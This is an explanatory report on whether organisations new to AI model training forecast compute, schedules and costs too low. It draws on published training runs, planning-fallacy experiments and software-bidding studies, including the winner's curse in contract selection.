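# Accuracy of AI training compute and schedule forecasts by inexperienced organisations

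## What does an organisation forecast when it plans to train a model?

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. It uses hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), for weeks or months. Before training starts, the organisation has to forecast how much computation it will need, how long it will take and what it will cost. These forecasts determine how many chips the organisation rents or buys and how much money it has to raise. An organisation that has trained similar models can consult its own records. The question is whether newcomers, who have no such records, tend to forecast too low as a result.

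### From data to release

Work on a language model begins with data. Engineers collect text and code, remove duplicates and junk, and split the rest into tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a lecture at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States for people who know supercomputers but may be new to training, calls this stage "the first wall". Redoing the split for two trillion tokens can use up a whole allocation of machine time.

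The organisation next runs small experiments to settle the model's design, the mixture of data and settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the parameters. The final training run then produces the weights (another word for parameters) of the model that the organisation means to release. This run is by far the longest single computation in many projects, and most published estimates cover only this run. The organisation then trains the model further to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools. Evaluation, safety testing and release follow.

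*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full timetable for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first finished version, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. The main run and two short stages that extended it took about 47 days, and later training took the last nine. Those nine days included a lot of repetition. For one stage, the team trained four copies at different learning rates for 36 hours, then spent another 12 hours or so evaluating, merging and checking them. Another stage needed only about 18 hours per sweep of settings but stretched over several days because the cluster was unstable. A plan that allowed for a single pass through each stage, with no interruptions, would have been too short even for a team that had done this before.

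The balance between the stages also varies. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the developer's first open-weight model. Reflection ran the main training on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, then used about 10,500 GPUs for roughly four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from graded results. A forecast of how long training will take is therefore of little use unless it is clear which stages it covers.

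### The standard estimate

Most planners start from a rule of thumb for compute, the amount of arithmetic that training uses. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When a model processes a token, each parameter is used in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this backward pass takes about twice as many operations. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, divides the backward pass into two operations per parameter to carry the error signal back to the layer below and two to work out the change to the parameter itself. Together with the first two, these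 make the rule's six operations per parameter for each token.

The rule leaves out some computation, chiefly comparing tokens with one another across a passage. Kaplan and colleagues dropped that term because it is small when the passage is short relative to the model's width, and for Beam's main run it came to about 2% of the total. Counting the wrong parameters can cause a larger error. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, so the formula needs the 23.4 billion parameters active for each token. Using all 501.3 billion would make the compute estimate about 21 times too high.

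With the right count, though, compute in FLOP is the easy part of the forecast, because it follows almost directly from two numbers that the organisation chooses. Regulators rely on developers being able to make this estimate. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the large run begins, and accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30%.

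Time is harder, because it depends on how much useful work the chips do:

elapsed time = compute ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation × effective training time)

Manufacturers specify a chip's peak speed. Nvidia's H100, for example, can in theory perform about 989 trillion operations a second (989 teraFLOP/s) at the numerical precision common in training. No training run gets near that, because chips wait for data, memory and each other. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that training achieves while it is running. Engineers usually call it model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), and *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) defines it as the model's observed operations per second divided by the combined peak of all the chips.

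Effective training time is the share of elapsed time in which a run makes lasting progress. *MoFa* (2025), a framework for predicting training performance, excludes time spent starting up, recovering from faults, and saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state from which a run can resume. A crash loses the work done since the last checkpoint, so those hours do not count as progress, even though the chips were busy.

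Cost follows from time:

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

A GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour. The bill includes hours lost to crashes and restarts, because the organisation still has the chips during that time.

### An invented example

Suppose an organisation plans to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 4,096 chips with a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s each. These numbers are invented. The rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The training time then depends on two percentages.

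| Invented example | Optimistic inputs | Less favourable inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% |
| Effective training time | 100% | 80% |
| Compute in FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Elapsed time | about 45 days | about 75 days |
| GPU-hours | about 4.4 million | about 7.4 million |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | about $8.8 million | about $14.7 million |

Each change looks modest alone, but they multiply, and together they add two-thirds to both the schedule and the cost. The model, the data and the number of operations are identical in the two columns, so the forecast is exactly right in FLOP but far too low in GPU-hours.

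The formula predicts the length of a real run reasonably well if the planner already knows the utilisation and the share of time spent on progress that is kept. Training Beam, which has 23.4 billion active parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reflection's chips each had a peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s. Utilisation averaged 18% over the steps executed, and 77% of the elapsed time went into progress that was kept. With these inputs, the formula gives about 20 days, and the run actually took 21.9. A planner who used the optimistic column's 40% utilisation and assumed no interruptions would have expected seven days.

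Beam's record also shows that the two percentages are related. Utilisation was 21% while the run was steady, but it took a while to recover after each restart, which pulled the average down to 18%. An interruption therefore delays the run both while it is stopped and while it returns to full speed.

A newcomer has to choose a utilisation figure for its forecast, and published figures cover a wide range. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites 38% to 41% for Meta's Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, and Ettinger and colleagues report 41% for their 32-billion-parameter model. Foreman reports roughly 17% to 22% for a 20-billion-parameter model on Argonne's Aurora supercomputer, which uses Intel chips, and 9% to 12% for a 2-billion-parameter one. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the teams, because the chips, the models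 and the peak speeds used to calculate utilisation all differ.

*Correction: the last sentence above slipped into the first person and is garbled. It should read: "These figures do not rank the teams, since the chips, the models and the peak speeds in the denominator all differ."*

For the invented model, 20% utilisation would mean 90 days even without a single interruption.

Organisations publish their effective training time less often, but Olmo 3's figures allow a rough estimate. At the quoted speed of 1,960 tokens a second per GPU, training on 5.5 trillion tokens takes about 32,500 GPU-days. The team used 512 GPUs for 9.5 days and 1,024 for another 35, a total of about 40,700 GPU-days. If the quoted speed held whenever the run was going, about 80% of the time was effective.

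The price of GPU time also changes. Ettinger and colleagues valued their 56 days at $2.75 million, based on $2 per GPU-hour. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), one-year contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The invented run's 4.4 million GPU-hours would cost about $7.5 million at the first rate and $10.4 million at the second. List prices for shorter rentals are higher. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs found H100s at $3.99 an hour from the provider Lambda and $5.97 for prepaid blocks at Amazon.

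If a training run goes slowly, an organisation that bought its chips mainly loses time, because it has already paid for most of the run, whereas a renter pays for every extra day. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that H100 hardware for hypothetical projects in Brazil and Mexico would cost about $13.8 million for a 90-day run or $8.3 million for a 150-day one. Electricity would add about $0.1 million.

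### Comparing a forecast with the outcome

The overrun ratio is the actual figure divided by the forecast. If the organisation in the example forecasts 45 days and takes 75, its ratio is 1.67. A ratio below 1 means the organisation finished early or under budget.

One ratio is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because the forecaster may have been unlucky. Several forecasts can be judged on both bias and accuracy. Bias is the average error, counting whether each forecast was too low or too high. Accuracy depends on the average size of the errors, regardless of direction. For example, suppose two teams each forecast 60 days for each of two runs. The first team's runs take 40 and 80 days, so its forecasts have no bias but miss by an average of 20 days. The second team's runs both take 70 days, so its forecasts are biased low but miss by only 10 days. Evidence that newcomers forecast inaccurately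 therefore doesn't show that they forecast too low.

A forecast's measured accuracy depends on when it was made. Suppose the team with the 45-day plan sees its real speed in the third week, revises the plan to 70 days and finishes in 75. The ratio of actual to planned time is 1.67 for the original plan and 1.07 for the revision. Both ratios are correct, but only the first tests what the team knew before it began. Comparing a newcomer's first plan with an established laboratory's mid-run update would make the newcomer look worse than it is.

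Scope has to stay fixed as well. A team that must hand back its chips after 45 days can stop training then. With the less favourable percentages, the invented model would have trained on 9 trillion tokens by that point instead of 15 trillion, and its schedule would show no overrun. Real projects change scope for many reasons. Ettinger and colleagues set the learning-rate schedule of their 32-billion-parameter model for 5.93 trillion tokens and stopped at 5.5 trillion. After the first release, they continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Neither change need count as a forecasting error, but an outsider who compared the first plan with the last model could easily mistake either for one.

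### Whose experience, and what kind of number

In this report, an organisation is inexperienced if it has not completed a training run of similar size, even if its staff have done so elsewhere. A new company can hire engineers who have trained large models and know which problems to expect. But they will be working on a different cluster, and utilisation and interruptions depend partly on the particular machines, network and software.

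The definition should include model size because success with a small model may not carry over to a larger one. Foreman's group had already completed two runs of a 2-billion-parameter model when its attempts to train an 80-billion-parameter model failed numerically within the first 14 steps. "Similar" size has no exact boundary, and a laboratory with years of practice can still be inexperienced at the next scale it tries.

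Finally, the number itself may be an honest estimate of what the forecaster expects, a target that managers want met and may have set tight on purpose, or a sales promise meant to win over investors or customers. The 45 days in the invented example could be any of these, or the time the run would take if nothing went wrong. Only an honest estimate bears directly on the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take even when one knows that similar tasks took longer. If a company misses a date it never believed in, the miss is evidence about its incentives. An outsider who has only the press release usually cannot tell which kind of number it gives.

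## Do people underestimate tasks that are new to them?

Psychologists have tested honest estimates of this kind since the 1970s, mostly by asking students how long a task will take and then comparing their answers with the actual time. People often take longer than they expect, but beginners aren't necessarily the most optimistic. In several experiments, beginners overestimated the time a task would take, and people began to underestimate it only after some practice.

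### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), though most later work cites the 1979 version. They observed that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long their projects will take, despite long experience of missing their own schedules. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but people often underestimate even when they are penalised for it.

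Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people plan from the details of the project at hand, such as its steps and likely difficulties, even when they have good records of similar cases. Psychologists now call this the inside view. Taking the outside view means asking how long similar projects took. In *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) later made the same argument about decision makers, who tend to treat each problem as unique and so neglect statistics on past cases.

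The inside view tends to give low estimates because plans can go wrong in many ways. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather stays good. If a project faces ten independent disturbances, each with a 10% chance, it has about a 65% chance of meeting at least one. Planners who know this may add a margin for delays, but Kahneman and Tversky thought such margins were rarely large enough, because planners start from the original figure and stay too close to it.

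They also argued that people neglect the record more when a problem seems unique. If so, people should underestimate new tasks most. But *Backward planning*, a study of whether planning backwards from the goal makes forecasts more realistic, distinguishes plain underestimation from the planning fallacy, which in its strict sense requires some knowledge of the record. A laboratory that has never trained a large model has no record of its own to ignore, although it may know about other laboratories' delays. If it doesn't, a low forecast is a sign of ignorance, and better information might be enough to correct it.

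### The thesis study

In the best-known test, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*) telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The 33 students with a recorded finishing date had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, about 1.6 times as long. These averages leave out the other four students, who still hadn't finished when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later. Fewer than a third of all the students met their own best estimate, even though their projects were already near completion when they made it.

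The forecasts still contained useful information. Students who predicted longer times generally took longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual days.

The researchers also asked for a finishing date on the assumption that everything went as badly as it possibly could. Even these forecasts were about a week too short on average:

| Average for 33 students, in days | Best estimate | Worst-case estimate |
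|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 33.9 | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| Bias | 21.6 too low | 6.9 too low |
| Average miss in either direction | 22.6 | 23.2 |

Pessimistic estimates were about two-thirds less biased but no more accurate. Many of the best estimates were already within five or ten days of the actual time, so adding time made them too high. An organisation that lengthened all its forecasts by the same amount could also reduce their bias without making them more accurate.

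Buehler and colleagues regarded the thesis as a novel task because it was unusually large and had no external deadline. They therefore asked another group of students about ordinary tasks, such as writing an essay or cleaning a flat. The students expected their academic tasks to take 5.8 days and reported taking 10.7. They expected their other tasks to take 5.0 days and reported taking 9.2. Both kinds of task took about 1.8 times as long as expected, a slightly higher ratio than for the thesis. The comparison is rough, because the tasks and deadlines differed and the students reported their own finishing times, but it provides no evidence that novelty made the forecasts worse.

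The students' estimates seem to have been honest, since those who were told in advance that the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, the students felt 74% certain that they would finish their academic tasks on time, but they finished 37% of them on time.

### Why do estimates come out too low?

To test whether people ignore the outside view, Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they made a forecast. About 71% of their remarks were about their plans for the task, 7% were about past experience, and 3% were about problems that might come up. When students recalled earlier delays, they tended to blame passing circumstances, which gave them a reason to think this time would be different. In a separate experiment, the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the forecast.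 However, the recordings are weaker evidence than they look, because students who mentioned the past were not reliably more likely to finish on time.

Other psychologists think people do consult the past but remember it wrongly. Roy, Christenfeld and Jones (2012), in *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*, summarise this as the memory bias account, in which people remember a task as shorter than it was and so forecast too little time for the next one. Practice may make this worse, because as a task becomes familiar, its many small steps merge in memory into a few large ones and the whole seems shorter. Someone who has never done the task has no such memory and so no particular reason to guess too low.

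Another explanation is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to whatever number the estimator has just seen or thought of, even an irrelevant one. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) describes an experiment in which software professionals estimated the work in a project. The median estimate was 160 hours among those given no hint, 300 hours among those told that the customer expected 800, and 60 hours among those told that the customer expected 4. The researchers had told everyone to disregard the customer's figure.

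An estimator's own previous forecast can also act as an anchor, pushing the next forecast up or down. In another experiment in the book, software professionals' median estimate for a medium-sized task was 195 hours when they had just estimated a large task and 95 hours when they had just estimated a small one.

### What happens as people gain experience?

If people underestimate tasks because they ignore how earlier ones went, people new to a task should estimate at least as badly as everyone else, but they should do better if the cause is faulty memory of earlier tasks. Several experiments have varied how familiar people were with the task, and most of the results support the memory explanation.

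Boltz, Kupperman and Dunne (1998), in *The role of learning in remembered duration*, asked piano players to predict how long it would take to play pieces from their own sheet music. According to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, the predictions were 48% too high for recently learned pieces, 11% too high for well-learned ones and 19% too low for those the players knew extremely well. General experience at the piano made little difference, as players with an average of six months' experience showed the same pattern as players with an average of 11 years.

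Roy and Christenfeld found a similar change in 2007 with students folding paper rabbits, who overestimated how long the task would take before they had tried it but underestimated how long it had taken just after they finished. Students who had only looked at the instructions and a finished rabbit expected three rabbits to take 20 minutes, and folded them in 11. Another group folded the rabbits first, with no clock in the room, and then guessed that they had taken 10 minutes when they had taken 13.5. All four figures are medians.

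In a larger experiment, students folded one, three or nine rabbits and then predicted the time for three more. Students with more practice made more optimistic but also more accurate forecasts. Those who had folded one rabbit tended to guess too high, those who had folded three guessed too low, and those who had folded nine underestimated even more. The average error, regardless of direction, fell from 2.9 minutes after one rabbit to 1.9 after three and 1.4 after nine.

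Part of that gain in accuracy came from working faster. Students who had folded nine rabbits needed 3.5 minutes to fold three more, whereas those who had folded one needed 5.5, so the same percentage error amounted to fewer minutes. The average error fell from roughly 53% of the time taken to 41% and then barely changed. Nobody had told these students how long they were taking, and their optimism might have faded if someone had.

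The researchers' own account of a Tower of Hanoi experiment makes it poor evidence that complete novices underestimate how long a task will take. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Thomas, Newstead and Handley, who ran the experiment, recall in *The Impact of Prior Task Experience on Bias in Predictions of Duration* (2004) that people generally overestimated the time they would need. People underestimated it for the five-disk version only when they had just solved the three-disk one, so those who guessed too low already had experience with a smaller version of the task. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe the result differently, reporting that people with no experience made more optimistic predictions than people with some.

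Thomas and colleagues then tested the same idea with a toy castle that took about ten minutes to build. Students who had just built a single wall, which took around half a minute, expected the whole castle to take 435 seconds and needed 556. Students who had just built about half the castle expected 551 seconds and needed 498. In a second experiment, some students first solved the three-disk puzzle, an unrelated task. They predicted 413 seconds for the castle and took 614, an underestimate similar to that of students who had built a wall, who predicted 433 and took 599. Both groups seem to have started from the length of the task they had just finished and adjusted too little.

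Of the laboratory results, this one is closest to the situation of a new AI developer, which will usually have trained a small model before it plans a large one. A brief trial may mainly give the developer a low starting point for its estimate. Trying a large part of the real work first seems safer.

### Better forecasts or faster work?

Thomas and König (2018), in *Knowledge of Previous Tasks*, tested the effect of experience more directly, in three experiments with a total of 200 students. Every student formatted an essay on a computer, following a corrected copy. A week earlier, half had formatted the same essay and the other half had built a toy castle. In all three experiments, the students who had built the castle underestimated how long the essay would take, while those repeating the essay showed no reliable bias.

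In the third experiment, practice made students' forecasts more accurate by speeding up their work rather than by changing what they predicted. Students repeating the essay predicted 23.6 minutes and the others 24.3, but the repeaters finished in 22.7 minutes while the others took 31.4. The second experiment had similar results, and the repeaters clearly predicted a longer time than the others only in the first. Telling students how long their first task had taken made no reliable difference.

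An AI developer's second training run could come closer to its plan because engineers have fixed the software faults that slowed the first, even if the forecast was just as optimistic. Comparing only the runs' overrun ratios would then make the developer seem better at forecasting when only its engineering had improved.

In the first session of all three experiments, students underestimated the essay more than the castle, even though formatting and proofreading were the more familiar kind of work. In the third experiment, however, the castle forecasts were reliably low too. Unfamiliarity seems to weaken the tendency to underestimate without always removing it.

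### Outsiders and teams

If people underestimate because they are absorbed in their own plans, outsiders should forecast more accurately. Buehler and colleagues found that observers instead overestimated how long other students would take. Later results are mixed. Roy and colleagues count two studies in which observers were less optimistic than the people doing the task and three in which the bias was the same. In one of those three, about a software project, the people who would do the work made more accurate forecasts than the observers.

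In their own experiment, Roy and colleagues paired students and tossed a coin to decide who would do a task and who would watch. Both students estimated how long the task took, either before or after it was done. Workers and watchers both underestimated the time needed to count 250 sheets of paper and overestimated the time needed to find the spelling mistakes on a page. The direction of the error depended on the kind of task, and whether a student worked or watched made little difference.

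Outsiders can also miss things that the people doing the work know. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which teams of two or four people built a Lego model. The researchers asked for each team's total working time, adding up every member's minutes.

| Lego study | Two-person teams | Four-person teams |
|---|---|---|
| Builders' forecast of total work | 23 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Actual total work | 36 minutes | 53 minutes |
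| Overrun on the builders' forecast | 55% | 75% |
| Overrun on outside judges' forecast | 45% | 140% |

The builders realised that a larger team would spend more time coordinating, but underestimated how much. The outside judges, students at another university, expected four people to need less total work than two. Their estimates were slightly more accurate than the builders' for the small teams but far less accurate for the large ones. Psychologists call this neglect of coordination the team scaling fallacy. If everyone worked throughout, the small teams needed about 18 minutes and the large ones about 13, so doubling the team saved roughly a quarter of the time, rather than the half a naive planner would have expected.

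New laboratories also have to coordinate people, and they may be hiring quickly while they plan. Chips in a large cluster wait for one another too, so a planner who scales up from a small test might make a similar mistake about machines, although the Lego study is evidence only about people.

### How far do the experiments carry over?

Most of the tasks for which beginners overestimated how long they would need took a few minutes, and nothing could interrupt them. The students folding paper rabbits had the complete instructions and a finished example in front of them. Kahneman and Tversky's argument about accumulating disturbances could hardly apply, because the researchers had removed disturbances such as late supplies and machine crashes.

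The thesis study instead measured how many days students took to hand in their work, including days spent on other things. Training schedules also run in calendar time, with crashes, repairs and repeated stages, so the thesis study is the better comparison on this point. However, it can't isolate the effect of experience because it had no group of students who had already written a thesis.

Beginners' estimates also depend on whether they can see the whole task. A student with a diagram of every fold may allow too much time for each step, but won't leave a step out. A laboratory planning its first large run may not know to allow time for repeating a stage or replacing faulty network equipment. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen conclude that in complex professional work, people with closely relevant experience are better at identifying the activities a project will need, whereas a larger amount of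 loosely related experience helps very little. They also report that software companies with experience of similar projects bid higher than those without, the reverse of what the origami experiment would suggest.

Nearly all the estimators in these experiments were individuals, and most were students with little at stake. A laboratory's forecast passes through engineers, managers and sometimes investors, any of whom may change it. The piano study suggests that hired engineers' general experience may matter less than their knowledge of the particular system, though playing a known piece is very different from running a new cluster.

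With those limits in mind, the three explanations lead to different expectations for a new laboratory:

| Explanation | First large run | Later runs |
|---|---|---|
| People ignore the outside view | Too low, especially if the project seems unique | Still too low, because planners neglect their own record too |
| People remember past tasks as shorter | No consistent direction if nobody has done similar work; too low if hired staff rely on memory | More optimistic but more accurate, unless the laboratory keeps logs |
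| Estimates stay close to an earlier number | Too low if planners start from a short trial or another laboratory's best result | Close if the next run is similar; too low if it is much larger |

More than one of these explanations could apply to the same forecast. A team might start from a trial run, remember it as smoother than it was and never ask how other laboratories fared. The explanations also have different implications for established laboratories. If planners ignore even their own records, an experienced laboratory could be as optimistic as a new one. Anchoring gives the clearest reason to expect a newcomer to do worse, because the only runs it has completed are much smaller than the one it is planning, although an established laboratory that is scaling up tenfold has the same problem.

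## Do organisations new to a kind of project estimate too low?

Companies that are new to a type of software project tend to give lower estimates than companies that have done similar work. Researchers can less easily tell whether those estimates are also less accurate, because they rarely see both groups finish the same job. In large construction projects, inexperience is also hard to separate from other causes of low estimates, because the builders may be new to the task, rely on new technology and have reasons to quote a low figure, all at once. In business, unlike in the laboratory studies of students, someone usually chooses among the estimates before the work begins.

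### Thirty-five bids for one system

*An empirical study of software project bidding* (Jørgensen and Carelius, 2004) is the closest direct test. It compares bids from 35 consultancies, all based on the same specification, for a web-based system that Simula Research Laboratory in Norway needed to keep track of its software studies. Simula had invited 81 consultancies to bid.

Jørgensen's *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates* reports that companies with documented experience of similar projects bid about 60% more on average than companies without it. The less experienced companies were typically smaller and younger, and such companies may bid low on purpose to win their first client of a certain kind. After adjusting for company size and other influences on price, Jørgensen still found a substantial gap and concluded that it came mainly from over-optimistic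 estimates.

The bids alone can't support that conclusion. Suppose a newcomer bids $100,000 and an experienced company bids $160,000. The 60% gap could arise because the work would cost either of them $160,000 and the newcomer bid far too low, or because it would cost either of them $100,000 and the experienced company added a generous margin. Jørgensen and Carelius compared bids with other bids, and 31 of the 35 companies never built the system, so nobody knows what it would have cost them.

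Before the study's main round, 17 of the companies had given rough prices for a smaller system, based on a brief and incomplete description. In the main round, these 17 bid about 280,000 Norwegian kroner on average, while the other 18 bid about 170,000. Jørgensen and Carelius put the difference at about 70%.

Jørgensen and Carelius originally suggested that the 17 companies bid more because they had allowed for a lot of uncertainty when the description was vague, and then removed too little of that allowance when the full specification arrived. They called this precautionary bidding. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen instead attribute the higher bids to a better understanding of the project. If Jørgensen and Carelius were right, the higher bids contained leftover caution and weren't necessarily more realistic.

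A follow-up study found only weak evidence that bidding twice has an effect. In *The Effects of the Format of Software Project Bidding Processes*, Jørgensen asked 30 outsourcing companies in Asia and Europe to price a full and a reduced version of another system. Some companies saw the reduced version first, and others saw the full version first. Both specifications were detailed, so the two groups faced similar uncertainty.

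| Average bid | Companies that saw the full version first | Companies that saw the reduced version first |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | $12,589 | $15,482 |
| Reduced version | $8,841 | $11,195 |

Companies that started with the reduced version bid about 23% more for the full one. But bids for the full version varied so widely, from $2,000 to $37,000, that the difference could easily be due to chance.

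The first bids averaged $12,589 for the full system and $11,195 for the reduced one, a difference of about $1,400. Yet when companies had to price the extra features separately, they put them at around $4,000. Jørgensen suggested that companies may base a first price on what projects of that general type cost, and look closely at the features only when they revise it. If so, a company that puts an unfamiliar project in the wrong category would start from the wrong figure, however detailed the specification.

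### What happened when four companies built it

Simula hired four of the original bidders to build the system separately, each for a fixed price. *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, by Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus, follows the projects from bid to delivery. Each company supplied a project manager and two developers, and the researchers checked that the developers had similar qualifications. All four companies delivered late.

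| Company | Took part in the earlier pricing round | Calendar days taken | Researchers' rating of the schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | More than 81 | Poor |
| B | Yes | More than 81 | Fair |
| C, the cheapest | No | 79 | Poor |
| D, the most expensive | Yes | 65 | Good |

The two companies from the earlier pricing round kept closer to their schedules, but they had also asked for more money and more time. The four projects took a fairly similar number of days, and the promised times did not correlate with the actual times. Much of the difference in overruns therefore came from how much time each company had promised to take.

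Company A's schedule slipped by 58%. The consultant who estimated the project for the company had no other part in it, and one of the developers went on a long holiday halfway through. The project manager considered cancelling to avoid losing more money, but the company decided to finish the work to its usual standard to protect its reputation. Simula got a better system than it had expected for the price. Anda and colleagues thought the company would probably have had to renegotiate if the project had been larger.

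The evidence on cost is less clear. Jørgensen reports overruns of 130% to 174% for the three companies that Simula chose at least partly on price, and 15% for the one it chose mainly for competence, whose price was more than seven times the lowest. But Anda and colleagues write that they did not measure cost overruns, because the prices were fixed. They also describe the selection differently, saying that they ruled out unsuitable bidders until eight remained and then picked four with widely different prices. Jørgensen's percentages presumably refer to the companies' own costs, which are hard to check from outside.

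Neither account compares experienced companies with newcomers, because the researchers had made sure that all four companies had enough experience for the job. The four projects do make it more plausible that low bids in this round were unrealistic, and inexperienced companies had bid lower. This is only indirect evidence from four cases that newcomers estimate too low, but it is stronger than the evidence from the bids alone.

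### Which kind of experience helps?

A company might bid low to win a first contract, so estimates made outside a bidding contest are a useful check. *The Impact of Project Planning Team Experience on Software Project Cost Estimates* (McDonald, 2005) analysed 135 teams that had taken part in a planning exercise. Their cost estimates depended on the members' average experience and on whether anyone in the team had worked on a similar project. Jørgensen regards this as the same pattern as in the Norwegian bids, with less experienced teams giving lower estimates. The teams had no contract to win, so strategic bidding can't explain the pattern.

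McDonald's second factor matters for a new organisation because the organisation could hire someone who has worked on a similar project. The exercise suggests that even one such person can change a team's estimate.

Morgenshtern, Raz and Dvir (2007) examined errors as well as estimates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that, in this study, software professionals with more years of relevant project experience predicted time more accurately. Of the software results, this is the most direct evidence on accuracy, but it concerns the estimators' own experience rather than their company's.

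Closely relevant experience may matter so much because people with little skill in a task also lack the knowledge to see what they are missing (the Dunning–Kruger effect).

Jørgensen, Faugli and Gruschke, in *Characteristics of Software Engineers with Optimistic Predictions*, examined which individuals are most optimistic. In one of their studies, 20 professionals estimated and then completed five programming tasks, which took them between 30 and 60 hours in all. The less skilled developers tended to make more optimistic estimates. But the researchers measured skill by how long the tasks took, and optimism by how far the estimate fell short of that same time. A developer whose tasks happened to take unusually long would have looked both less skilled and more optimistic, so the link may be partly an artefact. They also found that much of the variation between people seemed to be random.

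Experience doesn't automatically make forecasts accurate. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a training method called the Personal Software Process, in which developers compare their estimates with actual times and analyse the differences. Independent studies found no improvement in accuracy. In another study, developers who reflected on what had gone well or badly in their earlier estimates did no better than those who hadn't.

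The industry as a whole also has plenty of experience and still underestimates. *A survey on software estimation in the Norwegian industry* (2004) covers 52 projects at 18 companies and reports an average effort overrun of 41%. It also concludes that accuracy had changed little in 10 to 20 years, and that managers tended to overrate the accuracy of their own company's estimates. Jørgensen puts the average cost overrun across software projects at about 30%. A few very late projects pull these averages up, so the typical project does somewhat better. The median overrun for projects above 100 hours is about 20%.

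The average software project overruns by about 30%, so a newcomer that overruns by 30% is about average. To show that inexperience makes forecasts worse, a study would have to find clearly larger overruns among newcomers on comparable work.

### The winner's curse

An overrun can also come from how a client or investor chooses among estimates. People who pick the lowest or most attractive estimate tend to pick one that is too optimistic, even if the estimates are accurate on average. Economists call this the winner's curse.

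Suppose five companies would each need 100 days to build a system, and they estimate 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 days. The estimates are right on average. But if a client invites all five to bid and accepts the shortest estimate, 70 days, the project will overrun by 43%. The average overrun is smaller with fewer bidders. The table shows the average result when the client invites some of these companies at random and accepts the shortest estimate.

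| Companies invited | Average winning estimate | Actual time divided by that estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 days | 1.00 |
| 2 | 85 days | 1.18 |
| 3 | 77.5 days | 1.29 |
| 4 | 73 days | 1.37 |
| 5 | 70 days | 1.43 |

The effect also grows when estimates are more scattered, which could make newcomers seem biased when they are only inaccurate. Suppose a job takes 100 days. Three experienced companies estimate 90, 100 and 110 days, and three newcomers estimate 60, 100 and 140. Both groups average 100 days, but the average error is about 27 days for the newcomers and about 7 for the experienced companies. The client chooses the newcomer that estimated 60 days, and the project overruns by 67%. The newcomer that estimated 140 days doesn't get the contract, so its overestimate is never recorded. After many such rounds, records of finished projects would make it look as if newcomers nearly always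 estimate too low.

Software bids vary enough for this to matter. Anda and colleagues found that the 35 bids varied about three times as much, relative to their average, as tender prices for Norwegian road projects of similar cost. In simulations, Jørgensen and a colleague gave each bidder an expected profit of 25% and let the lowest bid win. With realistic uncertainty and optimism, five competent bidders were enough to leave the winner with a substantial loss in several scenarios.

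Competent companies can be at a disadvantage in such a contest. They may see more of the work a project needs and so bid higher, while a client who can't judge competence has little reason to pay the difference. Jørgensen adds that competent companies are more likely to plan for higher quality, which costs more at first but less over the life of the software. A client who chooses on price can therefore end up with both the most optimistic estimate and a less able company.

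Data from an online marketplace fit this account. Jørgensen's *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers* analysed nearly 4.8 million bids for 785,326 small projects and concluded that clients who put a lot of weight on low price made their projects more likely to fail. Failure isn't the same as an overrun, and clients who shop mainly on price may differ from others in other ways, such as how clearly they describe what they want. But with this much data, the pattern is unlikely to come from a few bad contracts.

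A very low estimate can also be a sign of skill. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe another project for which seven companies bid and then completed the work. The company with the lowest time estimate, only 18% of the median, was the most competent. It finished on time and within its predicted hours, and its work was of good quality.

Bidders can protect themselves by raising their estimates when they expect many competitors. For typical software projects with five to ten bidders, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suggest adding about 15%. The right amount depends on how uncertain the bidder's own estimate is and on what its rivals will do, which a newcomer is badly placed to judge. If its rivals don't raise their bids too, the newcomer may also lose the work by bidding too high.

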